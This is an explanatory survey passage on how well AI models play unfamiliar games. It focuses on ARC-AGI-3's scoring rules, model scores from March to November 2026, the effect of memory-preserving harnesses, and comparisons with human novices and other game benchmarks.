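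Pausing a game can greatly affect how well a model plays it. Luo and colleagues compared the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with Gamer, a smaller model trained on about 2,400 hours of gameplay, on four game benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 with the games paused and 17.6 with them running, while Gamer averaged 33.9 and 29.5. Gameplay training therefore seems to help most when a game requires quick reactions. But Gamer's own held-out tests were two side quests in Honkai: Star Rail, a game it had trained on.

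There is a stronger case that two agents from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, can play unfamiliar games. ByteDance reports that Game-TARS, which uses ordinary keyboard and mouse actions, played almost as well as newcomers in 3D browser games it hadn't trained on. In 2025 it reported that Lumine, which learned mainly from the open-world adventure Genshin Impact, completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail and 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves without further training. However, *GameWorld* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, describes Lumine's transfer as involving game-specific fine-tuning. Hours of continuous play are much closer to playing a whole game than SIMA's short tasks are. But Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer as Genshin Impact, and Wuthering Waves closely resembles it, so Lumine's success is weak evidence that it could play a randomly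 chosen game.

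## How do AI systems compare with people on games neither has seen?

The surest way to test an AI system on an unfamiliar game is to write a new one and keep it private. On 25 March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 new games. According to the foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human designers made each game by hand, and players get no instructions, rules or stated goal. The public can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test AI companies' models and reserves the last 55 for a competition.

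### Games without instructions

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Players have up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games they can click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, which removes many of the cues that help people in ordinary games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier.

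ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. They played each game once. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so a typical player's entire time with a game would fit within the survey's ten minutes of practice.

A game entered the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person does not finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the whole game in 145 attempts, or 42%. Only six of the games were finished by more than half of their players. An AI system that completes nearly every game does better than the typical newcomer.

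### How the scoring works

ARC Prize measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to finish a level:

level score = (human baseline / AI's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it took 100, it would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

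(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 = 47%

The benchmark score is the average score across all games. An AI that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best first-time player on each level as the human baseline. In April 2026, it switched to the median player and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. In at least one level, an early choice without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so a baseline set by one very efficient player partly measured luck. The higher maximum lets a player make up for one poor level by doing well on others. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is still a higher standard than the survey's novice.

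### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The scores below are for the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. Scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the two for GPT-6 Astra, which come from ARC Prize's separate analysis of that model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
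| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Many smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October. Their scores matter little for the survey item, which is about what the best-resourced labs can do.

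For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing games. Most often, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out from this how to win. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never realized that it should use the two together to copy the pattern in the corner.

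The models also treated new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and wasted moves as a result. Finishing one level didn't always help a model with the next. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets.

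ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives good evidence that Astra overcame all three failures, although it does not check Astra against this list. In its notes, Astra recorded which square to click for each operation and wrote out sequences of moves in a shorthand it had devised for the game. It was describing the new game's own rules, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82. Later levels depend on rules from earlier ones, so a model that misunderstood or forgot those rules could not have scored 99.9%.

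Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting and with its reasoning preserved between moves, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after AI learned to finish the games. Part of the difference may be because people earned a $5 bonus for finishing a game and nothing for saving moves. Astra also had no limit on its reasoning time before each move. The run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

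### What did the harness contribute?

Astra's two scores come from the same model run with different surrounding software, called a harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses its hidden reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and compresses the older parts of a long session (compaction). Neither harness gives the model the rules or the goal.

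| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra beat its own best Standard score by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also corrects a common comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also relied on a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

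OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The model finished all six levels of cd82, the painting game Opus 4.7 had failed at. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores from both harnesses.

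The adapter gives the fairer comparison with a human novice. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, whereas a model in the Standard harness has only its notes to work from. The survey question is also about what a lab could build, so general-purpose memory software counts as part of the system.

Other harnesses give the model tools that the human players didn't have. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked their predictions against the game. Astra's 99.9% score did not depend on these tools.

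Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema around the same idea. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in July. But this was on the public games, which harness designers can study in advance, so the score can be misleading. In an example from the technical paper, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game and left it at 0% on another.

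Developers can also train a system for a particular benchmark. ARC Prize suspects that companies' models had learned from material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour codes without being told them. To make this harder, ARC Prize made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. The survey allows training on other games, so practice on similar puzzles would not disqualify a model, but it would make a high score weaker evidence about other kinds of game. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, which suggests that a system developed for these puzzles can do well without being able to play much else.

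### Do people still learn new games faster?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that people still pick up unfamiliar games much faster than AI. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their prediction of "almost certain failure" for a language model facing a new game.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises three reasons AI struggles with unfamiliar games. Programs that learn by trial and error become expert at the exact game they practised, but may fail if its colours or layout change. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most video games do not provide. Language models have learned mainly from text and have little experience of how moves change a game. Their successes in well-known games often relied on software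 written for those games.

Earlier tests supported this view. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini failed most levels of 118 simple arcade-style games. Togelius tried language models on an updated version of an older game-playing benchmark and concluded that all of them failed, as he says in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

The ARC-AGI-3 scores since September show that "almost certain failure" is no longer true of short, turn-based puzzle games. They also weaken the argument about planning, because a model that can write a game's rules as a program can use it as a simulation to test moves before making them. Togelius and his colleagues describe programming as a kind of game that AI has already mastered, and that skill helps with other games. It will help less when a game has too many rules to write down or hides much of what is going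 on.

Their proposed test is much harder than ARC-AGI-3. An AI would have to win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about the playing time a person needs, which might be tens of hours per game for a skilled player. They wrote that researchers were "nowhere near solving" this and "not even seriously attempting" it. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's seven-minute puzzles doesn't refute that. But the survey's random-game milestone requires only a novice's standard after ten minutes, so an AI could meet it and still fail this test.

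Some separate evidence suggests that models learn poorly over longer periods. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on repeated games of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and found little sign of improvement. The report appeared on 1 July, two months before Astra, so it may not describe the best models of December. It also concerns learning across games, which matters less for a ten-minute limit than learning within one.

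### Games closer to a random draw

ARC-AGI-3's designers avoided anything resembling existing games, so its puzzles are not typical of the games people play. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, started from commercial games instead. They collected about 8,000 entries from App Store charts in 15 countries and from Steam's top independent games. They kept popular, highly rated games that a person could reasonably play within a few minutes, and narrowed these to 100. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, with keyboard controls and a running score. The researchers then played these versions and had the model fix the faults.

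The researchers then recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game without pauses. For the models, the game paused after every second of play. The model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and planned its key presses for the next second. A two-minute session usually took a model at least 20 minutes.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which gives near-total failures a lot of weight. A model that reached 20% of the human score on two thirds of the games and the minimum of 1% on the rest would average

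20^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 7%

The models made almost no progress on roughly 30% to 40% of the games and reached about 10% to 30% of the human score on most of the others. They beat the median person on only a handful of easy games.

Slow reactions do not explain most of this gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They were weakest on games that required memory, planning or working out how things behaved. ARC-AGI-3 tests the same abilities. The strongest models that Ying and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out before the models that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and scores on it have risen enormously since then. The 8.5% that Ying and colleagues reported is therefore a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra would score on the same games.

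The results in *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) are older still. The researchers tested models on ten complete games from the 1990s, including Doom II, Civilization and three whose titles they kept secret. The models received only images of the screen and a short description of the goals and controls, and the games kept running while the models computed their next action. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, each completing an average of 0.48% of a game.

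In an easier version with three of the games, the action paused while the model chose a move. The best score was 1.6%, compared with 0.48% across all ten games, but pausing apparently didn't get the best models any further. Both scores match reaching a single checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, averaged over three games in one case and ten in the other.

The scores are also weak evidence of how the models compare with novices. Zhang and colleagues measured progress through the whole game and did not test a group of beginners. Someone who had just started Civilization would also have completed close to 0% of it after ten minutes. The recordings were more informative, because they showed that the models hardly got past the opening of any game.

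Newer models still have trouble with games that keep running while they choose a move. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by about two thirds when the games didn't pause. SIMA 2 can act while a game is running, but it has mostly demonstrated this while following a person's instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether it could keep up, because nothing in those games moves until the player does.
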